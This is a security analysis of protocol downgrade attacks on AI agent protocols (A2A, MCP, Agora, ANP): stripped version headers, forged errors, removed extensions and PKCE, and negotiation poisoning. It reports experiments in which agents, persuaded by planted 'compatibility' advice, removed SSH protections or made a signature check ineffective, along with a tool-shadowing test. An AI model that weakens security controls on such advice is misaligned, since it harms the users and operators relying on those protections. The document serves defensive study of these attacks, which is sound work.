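Version 0.3 clients do not have to send `A2A-Version`, so a server must treat a request without it as 0.3. An attacker can therefore change a 1.0 request's declared version to 0.3 just by removing the header.

A server that supports only 1.0 rejects the request. With 0.3 compatibility on, the server should apply the 0.3 rules, but the body is still in the 1.0 format. The two formats differ even for a simple text message over JSON-RPC:

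| | 0.3 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
| Sender's role | `user` | `ROLE_USER` |
| Text | `{"kind": "text", "text": "Hello"}` | `{"text": "Hello"}` |

Version 0.3 has no JSON-RPC method named `SendMessage`, so stripping the header should normally cause an error rather than a downgrade. To make the downgrade work, the attacker would also have to translate the body into 0.3 and the reply back into 1.0. The client would then treat the exchange as 1.0 while the server applied the rules of 0.3. An attacker in that position can already read and change the whole message, so the downgrade would probably gain them little.

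The result also depends on how strictly the server follows the rule. A lenient server might ignore the missing header, recognise the 1.0 format and process the request normally. The Python SDK added server-side validation of the header in an April 2026 pre-release, according to the release notes for a2aproject's *a2a-python v1.0.0-alpha.1* (2026).

Developers can omit the header by mistake, and the specification's examples make this more likely. The first example is a message in the 1.0 format with no `A2A-Version` header, which a server must treat as 0.3. An example for JSON-RPC combines `A2A-Version: 0.3` with the 1.0 method `SendMessage`. A developer who copies either example is relying on the server to accept the mismatch between the version and the format.

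Unlike MCP, A2A does not repeat the version header in the body. If a gateway drops headers it doesn't recognise, the server has no other copy of the version to check. Clients may instead put the version in the URL, as in `?A2A-Version=1.0`, but the versioning rules don't cover requests whose header and URL give different versions.

The ADK-Rust server adds the negotiated version to its response. A client could compare this with the version it requested to detect a gateway that had dropped the version header. This check would not detect a deliberate attacker, who could also edit the response.

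### A forged version error

When a server returns a `VersionNotSupportedError`, it can list the versions it does support. An attacker who can replace the response to a 1.0 request could send this:

```
HTTP/1.1 400 Bad Request
Content-Type: application/problem+json

{
  "status": 400,
  "title": "Protocol Version Not Supported",
  "supportedVersions": ["0.3"]
}
```

If the client retries with version 0.3 and the server has 0.3 compatibility enabled, the retry succeeds and every later message can be genuine. If the server supports only 1.0, it answers the retry with a real `VersionNotSupportedError`, so the attacker has blocked the connection but not downgraded it.

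Unlike MCP, A2A doesn't tell the client to retry with a version from the list, so the outcome depends on the client's code. A2A Protocol requires SDKs to help clients negotiate the version and transport. It also advises clients that need the newest features to request specific versions and "avoid automatic fallback to older versions". The stated reason is that these clients could otherwise lose functionality without noticing, but avoiding fallback also defeats the forged error. For extensions, which are optional additions to the protocol, A2A forbids automatic fallback to an older version.

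An A2A client has one advantage over an MCP client because it has already read the card. If the card lists 1.0 at an address but the server there rejects 1.0, the card may be out of date, the operator may have made a mistake, or someone may have forged the error. A careful client could fetch the card again and report the mismatch before deciding whether to try 0.3.

### A blocked connection

The attacks so far require editing messages, which TLS prevents an attacker on the network from doing. But an attacker can also trigger a form of fallback in A2A by dropping packets, because the specification recommends that clients try another binding if their first choice fails. It doesn't define an order for trying the bindings.

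For the invoice agent, a client that supports both bindings and both versions starts with the first entry, gRPC at 1.0. If an attacker blocks port 5001, the client might continue to the next entry, gRPC at 0.3, and never reach the third, JSON-RPC at 1.0, which would have worked. This is an inference from the specification, and no published test shows an SDK behaving this way. But the order of entries in the example is realistic, because the Python project's sample card, which Ghumare reproduces, lists them in the same order.

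Using the same port for both versions would not prevent the attack. As in POODLE, the attacker can drop the first connection and let the second through without knowing what either contains.

If the server supports only 1.0, its card lists only 1.0 bindings. If an attacker blocks one, the client either moves to another, which must provide the same operations and login methods, or fails to connect. An operator who needs 0.3 can get partial protection by listing all the 1.0 entries first, so an attacker must block every 1.0 binding before the client tries 0.3. A client can protect itself more fully by choosing the version first and then falling back only between bindings at that version.

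a2aproject's *a2a-go v1.0.0-alpha* added automatic version negotiation to the Go client. Anyone who relies on such a feature should test what it does when the first entry is unreachable, since a client can choose correctly from an intact list and still fall back badly after a failure.

### What a client loses by using 0.3

Moving from A2A 1.0 to 0.3 weakens the rules that apply on top of the encrypted channel, but not the channel itself. Both specifications require HTTPS or TLS in production and recommend TLS 1.3 or newer.

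A2A already supported card signing in version 0.3, although the change log from A2A Protocol lists signature verification as a feature of 1.0 and JSON Web Signature, the format involved, as a new dependency. Ghumare dates the `signatures` field to 0.3, and A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Official Specification* for version 0.3.0 confirms this. It defines the field and the signature format, and its sample card contains a signature. Version 1.0 added exact steps for producing and checking signatures, including a standard way to write the JSON before signing. Without that standard, two programs can turn the same card into different bytes, and a valid signature then fails verification. Signing is optional in both versions.

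The change log also lists among the improvements in 1.0 support for mutual TLS, in which both the client and the server present certificates, but the 0.3.0 specification already let a card require it.

| Subject | 0.3 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version on each request | No required header | `A2A-Version` header |
| Card signatures | Optional, without a standard form of the card to sign | Optional, with exact steps for signing and checking |
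| Extra credentials needed during a task | Client sends them in a later A2A message | Agent receives them outside A2A, unless the parties have agreed otherwise |
| Logins through OAuth | Card cannot state that PKCE is required | Card can state this, and can offer a login method for devices without a browser |
| Access to tasks | Server's own policy | Server must return only tasks that the caller may see |

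The rule about extra credentials is probably the most important for security, although the change log does not list it. Suppose a client asks agent A to arrange a meeting, and A delegates the work to agent B, which needs a token for the user's calendar. Under 0.3, the client obtains the token and sends it in its next message, so the token can pass through A on the way to B. Under 1.0, B must arrange to receive the token outside A2A, such as over a direct HTTPS connection, unless the parties have agreed to send it through A2A. The 1.0 specification warns that credentials sent through a chain of agents are exposed to every agent in it. An attacker who controlled A could therefore gain from keeping the client on 0.3.

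According to Ghumare, version 1.0 also prevents an agent from treating a request for authorisation as the authorisation itself. A credential the agent receives during one interruption does not automatically cover later messages in the same task.

The differences in login between versions are smaller than they look. OAuth is a standard way for a client to get a token from a login server, and PKCE is an addition that stops someone who intercepts a login code from exchanging it for a token. A login server that requires PKCE does so whichever version of A2A the client uses, so a downgrade removes only the card's statement about PKCE. The change log also lists two older OAuth methods as removed in 1.0, one that can leak tokens through browser history and another that exposes the user's password to the client. But the later text of the specification still includes both, marked as deprecated, so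 a 1.0 card can still offer them.

The rule on access to tasks may make no difference if the server already applied it. In the Java SDK, the compatibility library translates 0.3 requests and passes them to the same agent code that handles 1.0, so any access check in that code applies to both versions. But a check attached only to the 1.0 routes would not run on a 0.3 request. An attacker could avoid it by using 0.3 directly, without interfering with anyone else's connection.

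## Downgrading extensions, login methods and negotiation in natural language

Two agents can use the newest version of A2A or MCP and still lose a protection, because some protections in both protocols don't depend on the version number. Extensions apply only when both sides support them, and many agents accept more than one login method. In some newer protocols, the agents write the terms themselves in ordinary language, so there may be no version number to compare.

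### Extensions

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) client lists its extensions among its capabilities, which modern versions include in every request. Each entry is an identifier with a settings object, which can be empty, and MCP has no standard way to mark an entry as required. If only one side supports an extension, that side must either return to the core protocol or reject the request. If an attacker deletes an entry from the client's list, the server can therefore continue without the extension or reject the request and still comply with MCP. An extension's designers should document what happens when the other side lacks it, so the outcome depends on what they wrote and whether developers followed it.

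An A2A agent lists its extensions in its Agent Card and marks each one as required or optional. A client turns an extension on by naming it in the `A2A-Extensions` header of a request. If the agent doesn't support the version the client asked for, A2A Protocol recommends that it ignore the extension and continue, unless the card marks the extension as required, in which case the agent must return an error. In both cases, the agent must not automatically switch to an older version of the extension.

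That ban prevents an unnoticed downgrade from version 2 of an extension to version 1. But if the extension is an optional safeguard, the ban may make the result worse, because the agent continues without the safeguard. A client could avoid this by naming both versions in the header, although an attacker could then delete the newer one.

The harm from losing an extension depends on what the extension does. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes one from Twilio that reports how quickly an agent responds, so that a voice system can pick a fast one. Without it, a caller might wait longer. The post also describes an extension from Identity Machines that adds a zero-trust handshake, in which agents must verify each other instead of relying on a trusted network. Without that handshake, an impostor could get in.

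### A signed payment, optional or required

When an agent buys something, the seller can't see a person clicking "buy". The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which works as an A2A extension, is meant to let the seller verify that the user authorised the agent to make that purchase. The buyer's agent presents a mandate, a record of what the user authorised. According to the payments company Eco, the mandate carries the user's signature or one made with an agent key that the user has authorised.

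Suppose a shop supports an extension of this kind, but also accepts ordinary orders and charges them to the customer's stored bank card. Its Agent Card includes this entry:

```
"capabilities": {
  "extensions": [
    { "uri": "https://pay.example/signed-mandate/v2",
      "required": false }
  ]
}
```

A buyer's agent orders one laptop and turns the extension on:

```
POST /a2a HTTP/1.1
A2A-Version: 1.0
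A2A-Extensions: https://pay.example/signed-mandate/v2
```

A compromised gateway deletes the last line and changes the order to ten laptops, but leaves the protocol version at 1.0. With the extension on, the shop would have compared the order with the signed mandate and refused it. Instead, the shop treats the order as ordinary and charges the stored card for ten laptops.

| Event | Extension optional | Extension required |
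|---|---|---|
| A gateway deletes the header | Shop accepts the order without a mandate | Shop returns an error |
| The buyer's agent asks for version 3, which the shop lacks | Shop accepts the order without a mandate | Shop returns an error |
| An attacker deletes the extension from the buyer's copy of the Agent Card | Buyer's agent sends no mandate, and the shop accepts the order | Buyer's agent sends no mandate, and the shop returns an error |

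An attacker could also change `required` to `false` in the buyer's copy of the card. This would only cause failed orders if the shop enforces the rule from its own configuration. AP2 recommends that merchants mark its extension as required, and an older guide from the A2A Project gives signed messages as an example of when to do so. However, a shop that requires the extension loses every customer whose agent doesn't support it, the same pressure that keeps old protocol versions available.

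An agent can use the flag to require an extension of its clients, but a client's header only lists the extensions it wants to use. A buyer's agent that insists on a mandate must therefore check that the shop turned the extension on. According to Aion, agents should list the active extensions in their response. This would reveal that a gateway had accidentally dropped the header, but perhaps only after the shop had charged the card. A malicious gateway could hide the omission by adding the missing entry to the response.

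In A2A's example, the message body also names the extension and carries its data. If a gateway deletes only the header, the name and data remain in the body, and a shop that checks for a mismatch between the two parts could reject the order.

Some gateways can remove extensions by design. Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements* documents a gateway whose rule for each extension can allow it, strip it or reject the message. The gateway can also require certain extensions on every incoming request and return a 400 error if one is missing. An operator could therefore use it to enforce the mandate, but one wrong setting could disable the mandate for every customer.

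### Login methods

An A2A client learns from the Agent Card how to log in. Suppose an agent accepts mutual TLS, OAuth or an API key, which is a fixed secret that the client sends with every request. An attacker who can edit the card could delete the first two from the list. A client that holds an API key will then use it, because it appears to be the only option. Anyone who sees the key in transit, for example through a compromised gateway, can reuse it until the operator replaces it. Mutual TLS avoids exposing a secret this way, because the client proves that it has a private key without sending it.

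The attack works only if the client has an API key or will get one, and the agent still accepts it. If the operator has disabled API keys, the login fails. An attacker may also be able to leave the card unchanged and forge a failed-login response instead, since A2A recommends that such responses include the login method the agent requires.

Moving a client from OAuth to an API key may matter less than it seems, because OAuth in A2A has weaknesses too. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) points out that A2A sets no limit on the lifetime of OAuth tokens, so a stolen one may work for days, and that tokens can give broader access than a task needs. An attacker who can edit the card might also prefer to replace the login server's address with that of their own server, which is impersonation rather than a downgrade.

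### The PKCE downgrade

A downgrade attack on OAuth removes PKCE, the protection against stolen login codes. With PKCE, the client generates a random secret, the verifier, and sends a hash of it, the challenge, with the login request. The login server returns a code through the user's browser. To exchange the code for a token, the client must send the verifier, and the server checks that the verifier's hash matches the challenge.

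RFC 9700, the IETF's 2025 guide to OAuth security, describes an attack on login servers that support PKCE but don't insist on it:

1. The victim starts to log in through a client. The client sends the hash of "abc" as its challenge and waits for a code.
2. The attacker starts a separate login through the same client, on the attacker's own computer, and deletes the challenge from the request.
3. The login server assumes that this login doesn't use PKCE, and issues a code with no challenge attached.
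4. The attacker gets the victim's browser to deliver this code to the client.
5. The client sends the code with the verifier "abc". The server has no challenge to compare it with, so it ignores the verifier and issues a token for the attacker's account.

The victim's client is now connected to the attacker's account. If the client is an agent that saves documents, it may upload the victim's files to the attacker's storage. The attacker did not have to be on the victim's network path, because they edited only their own request. OAuth's `state` value can prevent the attack by tying a code to the browser session that requested it, but some clients omit it and rely on PKCE instead.

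RFC 9700 requires the server to reject a verifier if the login request contained no challenge. A client sends a verifier only if it is using PKCE, so a missing challenge means something went wrong. A server that requires PKCE for every login is also safe, because it stops the attack at step 3.

Under rules added in MCP's 2025-11-25 revision, a client must check the login server's metadata, a public document that describes the server, for a field named `code_challenge_methods_supported` before logging in. If the field is missing, the client must refuse to continue, so an attacker who deletes it blocks the login but doesn't weaken it. By contrast, a dual-era client that receives an empty error during version negotiation may fall back to an older version of MCP.

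This check does not stop the attack described in RFC 9700, because the vulnerable server supports PKCE and lists the field correctly. The server has to be fixed as well. MCP requires login servers to follow OAuth 2.1, a draft revision of the standard that makes PKCE mandatory with few exceptions.

PKCE also has a weak option, "plain", in which the challenge is the secret verifier itself, so anyone who can read the login request learns it. An attacker could edit the metadata to list only "plain", but MCP requires clients to use the hashed method, S256, whenever they are technically capable.

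### Agora: what a hash guarantees

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) introduces Agora, which lets two agents agree on a protocol that nobody has standardised. Agora is designed partly to avoid the expense of running a language model on every message. The agents first negotiate in natural language and write their agreement in a plain-text protocol document. Their models can then write ordinary code, called a routine, to handle later messages. Each of those messages identifies the document by its hash. An agent that receives an unfamiliar hash can obtain the text, check it against the hash, and accept or reject the protocol.

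The check is

H(document) = hash in the message

If the hashes match, both agents have the same text. But any document passes the check if it arrives with its own hash. Suppose two agents both support document A, which requires a signature on every order, and an earlier draft B, which doesn't. If an attacker replaces A with B during the negotiation and supplies B's hash, both agents will find that the hash is correct, because the check doesn't test whether B is the best document they share.

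A hash also doesn't show whether one protocol document is newer or stricter than another, whereas version numbers show that A2A 1.0 is newer than 0.3. An operator therefore can't set a minimum version for protocol documents and needs a list of approved hashes instead. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, note that Agora agents can accept the hashes of older documents and that no central body controls which documents they use.

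Even with the right document, the two agents may behave differently, since each model writes its own routine. One routine might check the signature on every order while the other does not. A poor choice of document can also persist, because *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes routines as deterministic code that handles repeated requests without the model. Once the agents have turned document B into routines, nothing prompts either model to reconsider it.

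Agora also lets agents return to natural language when a routine fails unexpectedly. An attacker who can make routines fail, perhaps by damaging a few messages, might therefore move two agents from a strict format to free text. Nobody appears to have tested this attack, but it resembles POODLE, in which an attacker blocked connections to make a browser try older protocol versions.

### ANP and ACNBP: when the other agent is the attacker

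The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) also lets agents negotiate how they will communicate. Below that layer, it gives each agent a cryptographic identity and encrypts the traffic, which should stop an outsider from editing the negotiation but doesn't stop the other agent from lying. In what Wibowo and Polyzos call "negotiation poisoning", a malicious agent claims to need a weaker format for compatibility. For example, it might say it can't handle structured JSON and ask for plain text.

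That change could remove a useful check, because a program can reject a JSON message with an unexpected field, but plain text normally goes to the model, which may follow instructions hidden in it. A transcript check would not detect the attack, because both agents would have identical records of the conversation, including the lie. Wibowo and Polyzos describe the attack without testing it, and say that ways to enforce a minimum level of security in such negotiations "remain unexplored".

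*Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (Huang, Sheriff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more formal process with ten steps, from finding a suitable agent in a registry to recording the result. In the third step, the requesting agent sends a signed message with its protocol version, security settings and supported protocol extensions. Each candidate replies with a signed offer. An attacker on the path can't edit either message without breaking its signature. The messages also carry timestamps and one-time values to prevent an attacker from replaying old messages.

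Huang and colleagues recognise version downgrade as a threat to the extension mechanism. Their countermeasures include signing extensions, validating them and keeping a list of approved ones, but the paper doesn't specify how an agent should decide whether an offered version is too old. They base their security analysis on a threat model and report no attack tests.

Their worked example also shows that security can become one factor among several. A legal agent needs someone to translate a confidential contract. It rules out one candidate for insufficient security, but opens a session with another that offers only "basic security" because it costs less and delivers faster. It finally chooses a government-certified translator for its balance of security, certification and cost. Different weights, or a cheaper bid from a malicious agent, could have led it to accept the basic option. A fixed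 security requirement would have excluded that candidate regardless of price.

### Can another agent persuade a model to weaken security?

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which two language models negotiate security settings with each other, though they have tested bargaining over money and other goods. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) cites a study called AREG, in which one model tries to extract something from another. Models' scores for persuading and for resisting were only weakly correlated, at 0.33, so a model that is good at persuading may not be good at resisting persuasion. Every model scored higher at resisting than at persuading. Neither result shows how readily a model would give up encryption for compatibility.

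*Nothing Breaks* (Han, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested whether ordinary-looking advice could make an agent weaken an SSH server. While editing the server's configuration, the agent read a document that said the post-quantum key exchange caused connection failures with older clients and recommended a traditional method until someone fixed the problem. The document contained no suspicious instructions. A program then checked whether the finished configuration was valid and still included the post-quantum method, so the result did not depend on the agent's account.

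With OpenAI's gpt-5.1 and a simulated configuration, the results were:

| Where the advice appeared | Defence | Runs in which the agent removed the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (a neutral document) | None | 0 of 40 |
| A document | None | 40 of 40 |
| A tool's description | None | 40 of 40 |
| A server's instructions to the client | None | 40 of 40 |
| A document | A published detector of injected instructions | 40 of 40 |
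| A document | A prompt that prohibits this downgrade | 0 of 40 |

On a real OpenSSH configuration file, the undefended agent removed the protection in all 20 runs when the advice looked like routine engineering. It refused in all 20 runs when the same advice looked like an attack because the request openly told the agent to ignore its previous instructions.

The tool description and the server's instructions are the most relevant channels here, because an MCP server writes both. A malicious server could put its compatibility excuse in either one, and many clients would automatically pass it to the model. OpenAI's Agents SDK did not pass on server instructions, so that channel failed in all 40 runs until Han changed the client to pass them on.

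Other models behaved differently. Google's gemini-2.5-pro removed the protection in 19 of 20 runs with the detector in place, while Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 never removed it in 30 runs. But in a second experiment, where a document described a signature check in a software release script as "flaky", claude-sonnet-5 made the check ineffective in all 20 runs. Its report mentioned the security consequence in 18 of them. A model's record of preserving one protection is therefore poor evidence that it will preserve another.

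Han's agent worked alone on a file. In a real negotiation, the other agent could reply to objections and try a new excuse, which might make persuasion easier. But a model might also be less likely to follow advice from an unfamiliar agent than from a document in its own project. The rates also apply only to the models and wordings tested. Advice written as a proposed code change worked in only 1 of 20 runs.

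### Why the decision belongs in code

With the prompt that prohibited the downgrade, the agent never removed the post-quantum method in 200 runs across five attack strategies. But when the advice was about how long to keep using a key, which the prompt did not mention, the agent broke the security policy in 23 of 40 runs. A developer who relies on a prompt therefore has to predict every bad compromise that another agent might suggest.

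The model also gets little feedback when it mistakenly accepts weaker security, because the connection works and the task succeeds. If it breaks the configuration instead, the server won't start and the model can correct the error. In Agora or ANP, the task would probably also appear to succeed when a model agrees to a weaker protocol.

A program can instead accept only terms that someone has approved in advance. For protocol documents, the central check can be short:

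```
APPROVED = {HASH_SIGNED_ORDERS_V2, HASH_SIGNED_ORDERS_V3}

def may_use(document):
    return sha256(document) in APPROVED
```

The model can discuss any document with the other agent, but the program sends orders only under a document that passes `may_use`. This holds however persuasive the other agent is, as long as the model can't edit the list or send orders by another route.

Checking the format of messages is not enough to prevent a downgrade, because an offer of weak security can be well formed. For example, in *LLM-X* (2026), a design for negotiation between personal agents, every offer and acceptance is a typed JSON message, and a gateway blocks malformed ones by checking their structure before delivery.

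A strict list also rejects new documents that are safe, which conflicts with Agora's purpose of letting agents create new protocols without waiting for people. A compromise is to let the model negotiate the content of messages, such as the fields in an order, while fixed code controls authentication, encryption, signatures and user confirmation. The code then needs to check what the agents do as well as what they wrote down. After reading that the signature check was flaky, gpt-5.1 left the verification command in the script in all 20 runs but made the script ignore its result, so a program that only searched for the command would have approved all 20 scripts.

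## Who could force a downgrade, and what they would gain

Many attackers who could downgrade a connection between two agents could also do something worse. For example, a gateway that can change the version number on an order can usually change the order itself. How much an attacker gains from a downgrade therefore depends on what they could already do without it.

### On the network

If a connection has no TLS, an on-path attacker can make every change described so far, such as forging an error, shortening a list of versions or deleting a header. But the attacker can also read login tokens and rewrite tool calls in any version, so a downgrade usually adds little. A downgrade does help if messages carry a signature the attacker can't forge, such as the one on a payment mandate, and the receiver accepts unsigned messages. It also helps an attacker with only brief access, because a client that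 caches a false "legacy" result stays on the older version afterwards.

Unencrypted connections are probably more common inside companies than on the open internet, for example between a gateway and the servers behind it. *The Other Side of the MCP Threat Conversation* (Zavodchik, Fogel and Atias), an analysis from the security company Akamai, describes a common failure in which a server relies on network controls alone because only internal agents are supposed to reach it. Anyone who takes over a machine on that network may be able to edit the traffic.

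With TLS in place, an attacker on the network can only delay or block packets.

### At an intermediary

A gateway that decrypts traffic can edit it even when the TLS connections on both sides are sound. An attacker with full control of the gateway can already read tokens and alter requests, so a downgrade is more useful to someone with partial control. For example, a stolen administrator account might let an attacker set which errors the gateway returns, but not read the messages passing through it. A rule that answers modern MCP requests with an empty 400 error would make many dual-era clients fall back to a legacy version.

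An intermediary can also hide the use of an old version from the client. Suppose a client calls server A, which passes some of the calls on to server B. Each pair negotiates its own version, so the client and A can use 2026-07-28 while A and B use 2025-11-25. In the TypeScript SDK, `getProtocolEra()` returns whether the client's connection to A is modern or legacy, but it doesn't cover the connection between A and B. An attacker could downgrade that second connection without the client noticing.

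In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) built formal models of several ways to combine agent protocols, and judged chains of tool servers the riskiest. All five security properties they checked failed in the model of those chains. The failures they name involve trust and credentials, not versions. Their closest finding to a downgrade involves a bridge between two protocols, only one of which has a way to ask for the user's consent. If an attacker routes a sensitive operation through the other protocol, nobody asks the user, even if both protocols are at their newest version.

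### In control of discovery

A client often learns about another agent from a registry, a shared cache or the host of an Agent Card. TLS authenticates the host that sent this information but does not check whether the information is correct, so a compromised registry can send a false card over a valid TLS connection.

An attacker in this position can delete the newer versions from a card, but usually gains more by replacing the agent's address. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who registers a fake agent with a copy of a real agent's description. Other agents accept the fake and send it messages, including privileged instructions.

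Sometimes the attacker only needs to appear first in a list. Anbiaee and colleagues connected an MCP client to two servers, one legitimate and one malicious, that offered a payment tool with the same name. They ran the same payment task 100 times under each condition:

| How the client chose a server | What the attacker did | Runs that used the malicious server |
|---|---|---|
| First match | Appeared second | 0 of 100 |
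| First match | Appeared first | 100 of 100 |
| Best description | Added signs of trustworthiness to the tool's description | 100 of 100 |
| Best description, with ties broken at random | Copied the legitimate tool's description | 52 of 100 |

The attacker did not have to break any encryption or change a version. A downgrade is attractive mainly when the attacker can't redirect the client, for instance because the client connects only to approved domains. A false address would then fail, but a card without its 1.0 entries still leads to the real agent. That agent does the work and returns a normal result, so the user has little reason to suspect anything.

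### On the same machine as a local server

Malware that can replace a local server or change the client's settings doesn't need a downgrade, but a program with fewer privileges might be able to cause one. The TypeScript client first tests a temporary copy of a local server, and the program could make that copy fail by using up the machine's memory or locking a file the server needs at startup. If the program then let the real server start normally, the client would use a legacy version of the protocol.

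That program still couldn't read or edit the messages between the client and the server. It would gain only if the server's legacy code had a flaw that the program could exploit without doing so.

### As the peer

A malicious server can force a client that supports both modern and legacy versions onto a legacy one by answering the client's first request as an old server would. The server doesn't have to forge anything, and TLS doesn't prevent the attack because it only protects the answer from being changed in transit.

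A malicious client can also choose an old version. Zavodchik and colleagues predict that attackers might do this to reach old server code with weaker validation. They describe the attack for the `initialize` handshake, but it is at least as easy in modern MCP, where the client states a version in every request.

The Model Context Protocol migration guide shows how such code can survive an upgrade. An operator who already runs a legacy server with sessions can keep it and put a check in front:

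```
if (await isLegacyRequest(request)) {
  return oldHandler(request);
}
return modernHandler.fetch(request);
```

`isLegacyRequest` returns true when a request's `_meta` block doesn't contain the modern version details, so an attacker can reach `oldHandler` by leaving them out. If a developer has added a permission check only to the new handler, the attacker bypasses that check. The SDK's default HTTP server is less risky because it runs the same tool code for both versions, so a check inside a tool applies to both.

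Neither of these is strictly a downgrade attack, because one of the two parties deliberately makes the bad choice. But both work only because the other party still accepts an old version.

### Does TLS already solve the problem?

Someone might object that downgrades hardly matter if TLS is sound. An outsider can't forge a reply inside a TLS connection, and the parties at its ends don't need a downgrade to do harm. A gateway can rewrite traffic and a malicious server can return harmful output in any protocol version. On this view, operators would do better to secure their TLS connections and choose their peers carefully than to worry about version negotiation.

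This objection is right for many direct connections. If a TypeScript client runs outside a browser and connects to a fixed address with no gateway in between, an attacker on the network can only stop it from connecting. Zheng and Zhang's assessment also supports the objection. They divided agent protocols into six layers and compared four protocols. Transport security was the only layer they judged complete in all four, because all four rely on TLS.

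Other clients are less strict. An attacker who delays or blocks encrypted packets might still make the C# client start the legacy handshake, or make an A2A client move on to an address that uses an older version.

An attacker inside the connection also has less power than the objection implies. A gateway can rewrite an order but can't forge the user's signature on it, so it benefits if negotiation drops the signature requirement. A compromised registry may have no way to affect the connection between two agents except through the card it gives out. A malicious server can do harm in any version, but a legacy connection gives it some abilities that a modern one doesn't.

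### What legacy MCP brings back

In legacy MCP, a server can send requests to the client. It can ask the user a question, ask the client's model to generate text (called sampling), or ask which folders the client has made available (called roots). A request for the folders looks like this:

```
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 4, "method": "roots/list" }
```

The 2026-07-28 revision removed these requests, and a TypeScript client on a modern connection discards any that arrive. A modern server can still ask for the same things, but only in its reply to a request from the client:

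```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 21,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": { "folders": { "method": "roots/list" } }
  }
}
```

The client then repeats its original request with the answer included. By default, the TypeScript client does this automatically, using the same code that answers legacy requests. A malicious server therefore gains little new information from a downgrade, but it can then send requests even when the client isn't calling any of its tools. It also avoids the modern client's default limit of ten rounds of questions per call. If the client allows sampling without asking the user, the server could use these extra requests to run up the client's model costs.

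A downgrade can prevent an honest server from asking the client questions. The SDK's default HTTP server handles each legacy request separately, so it has no session through which to ask them. If a tool needs the user's confirmation before it deletes a record, the SDK rejects the call, so the attacker can cause an unconfirmed deletion only if the developer made confirmation optional.

Legacy mode can also bring back session identifiers. A server may store information, such as which customer account the user selected, under a session ID and retrieve it whenever a request includes that ID. If the server treats the ID as proof of identity, anyone who finds a user's ID in a log can use that user's session. Zavodchik and colleagues mention session IDs in web addresses as an example of weak handling, and web addresses often end up in logs. A server that also checks the caller's login on every request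 and ties each session to one user would refuse the stolen ID.

A third loss affects gateways that filter requests by their headers. In modern MCP, a tool's developer can mark an argument so that the client copies it into a header. Suppose a database tool marks its `region` argument, and a gateway blocks any request whose `Mcp-Param-Region` header has a value other than `eu`. The server rejects a modern request if the header is missing or doesn't match the argument in the body. A legacy request doesn't have this header, so a malicious client could ask for `us` and get past a gateway that allows requests without it. Some operators have a reason to allow them, because browser clients don't copy arguments into headers even in modern mode.

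In the TypeScript SDK, a downgrade doesn't remove the login protections added in the 2026-07-28 specification. These include checking which login server issued a code and keeping each login server's credentials separate. Developers have to turn the protections on, and once they do, the protections also apply to legacy connections. A developer who never turned them on doesn't get them by using the newest version.

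An attacker may gain more from a downgrade in A2A, because version 0.3 lets a client send credentials through a chain of agents, where a malicious agent can read them.

### Where a downgrade gains nothing

Many attacks on agent systems work in every version of the protocol. Zavodchik and colleagues describe tools that insert an argument directly into a database query, and tools that return any customer's record to a caller who knows the record's number. An attacker can exploit both through the newest version of MCP. Hidden instructions in a tool's output also work in the newest version. Zheng and Zhang report that MCP's specification requires servers to sanitise tool output, but that the reference SDK does not.

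An attacker may prefer the modern version. A modern HTTP server keeps no session, so it can send the state of an unfinished task to the client in a string called `requestState`, which the client returns with its next request. A malicious client could edit the string, for example by changing "waiting for approval" to "approved". The TypeScript SDK includes a function that protects the string with a MAC, but the developer has to set it up. On a legacy connection with a session, the SDK keeps the string on the server and sends the server's questions to the client directly, so the client can't edit the string.

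### Demonstrated and predicted attacks

Researchers have carried out downgrade attacks on TLS and SSH, but much of the evidence for agent protocols consists of predictions or of experiments on related problems.

| Attack or failure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A C# client fell back to a legacy version after an error that only modern servers send | halter73 observed it in testing, but a bug caused it, not an attacker |
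| Advice in a document led an agent to remove a protection from an SSH server | Han demonstrated it, but the agent was editing a file, not negotiating |
| A client used a payment tool on the wrong server | Anbiaee and colleagues demonstrated it, without a change of version |
| A sensitive operation avoided a consent check by going through another protocol | Zheng and Zhang found it in a formal model |
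| A client declares an old version to reach weaker server code | Zavodchik and colleagues predict it |
| An attacker delays a reply until a C# client falls back | The SDK's documentation implies it |

In December 2025, the security organisation OWASP (2025) published a list of the ten most critical risks to agent systems, developed with more than 100 contributors. The seventh, ASI07, is "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". According to LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, which restates the list as risks and controls, ASI07 covers protocol downgrade, interception, spoofing and replay. LatticeFlow pairs many of its controls with a specific test, but none of the four controls for ASI07 has one.

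PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* describes the threat as attackers forcing agents into legacy modes to "inject objectives or risk parameters". That would work only if the older mode lacked a check that the newer one has, such as a signature on the instructions. Neither mode of MCP signs tool calls, so an attacker who can edit a call doesn't need the downgrade. The OWASP list also predates the July 2026 revision of MCP, which introduced the fallback from modern to legacy versions. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the OWASP project, illustrated ASI07 with the fake agent described above, not with a downgrade.

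Anbiaee and colleagues included "absence of rollback protection or version pinning" among twelve risks in their comparison of MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP. They scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 3, multiplied the two, and counted a 6 as high. They rated MCP and Agora as high risk for updates and maintenance as a whole. In A2A, they expected a downgrade to bring back old errors in individual agents, but thought its OAuth logins would stop an attacker from taking over the whole network. ANP gives version hints but doesn't require agents to enforce them.

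These scores are expert judgements based on the protocols' designs, and Anbiaee and colleagues state that they did not use incident data. Their concern about MCP is mostly with a different kind of downgrade, in which someone reinstalls an old server release with a known flaw. A server can run the newest release and still accept an old protocol version, and an old release can have serious flaws even if nobody interferes with the negotiation.

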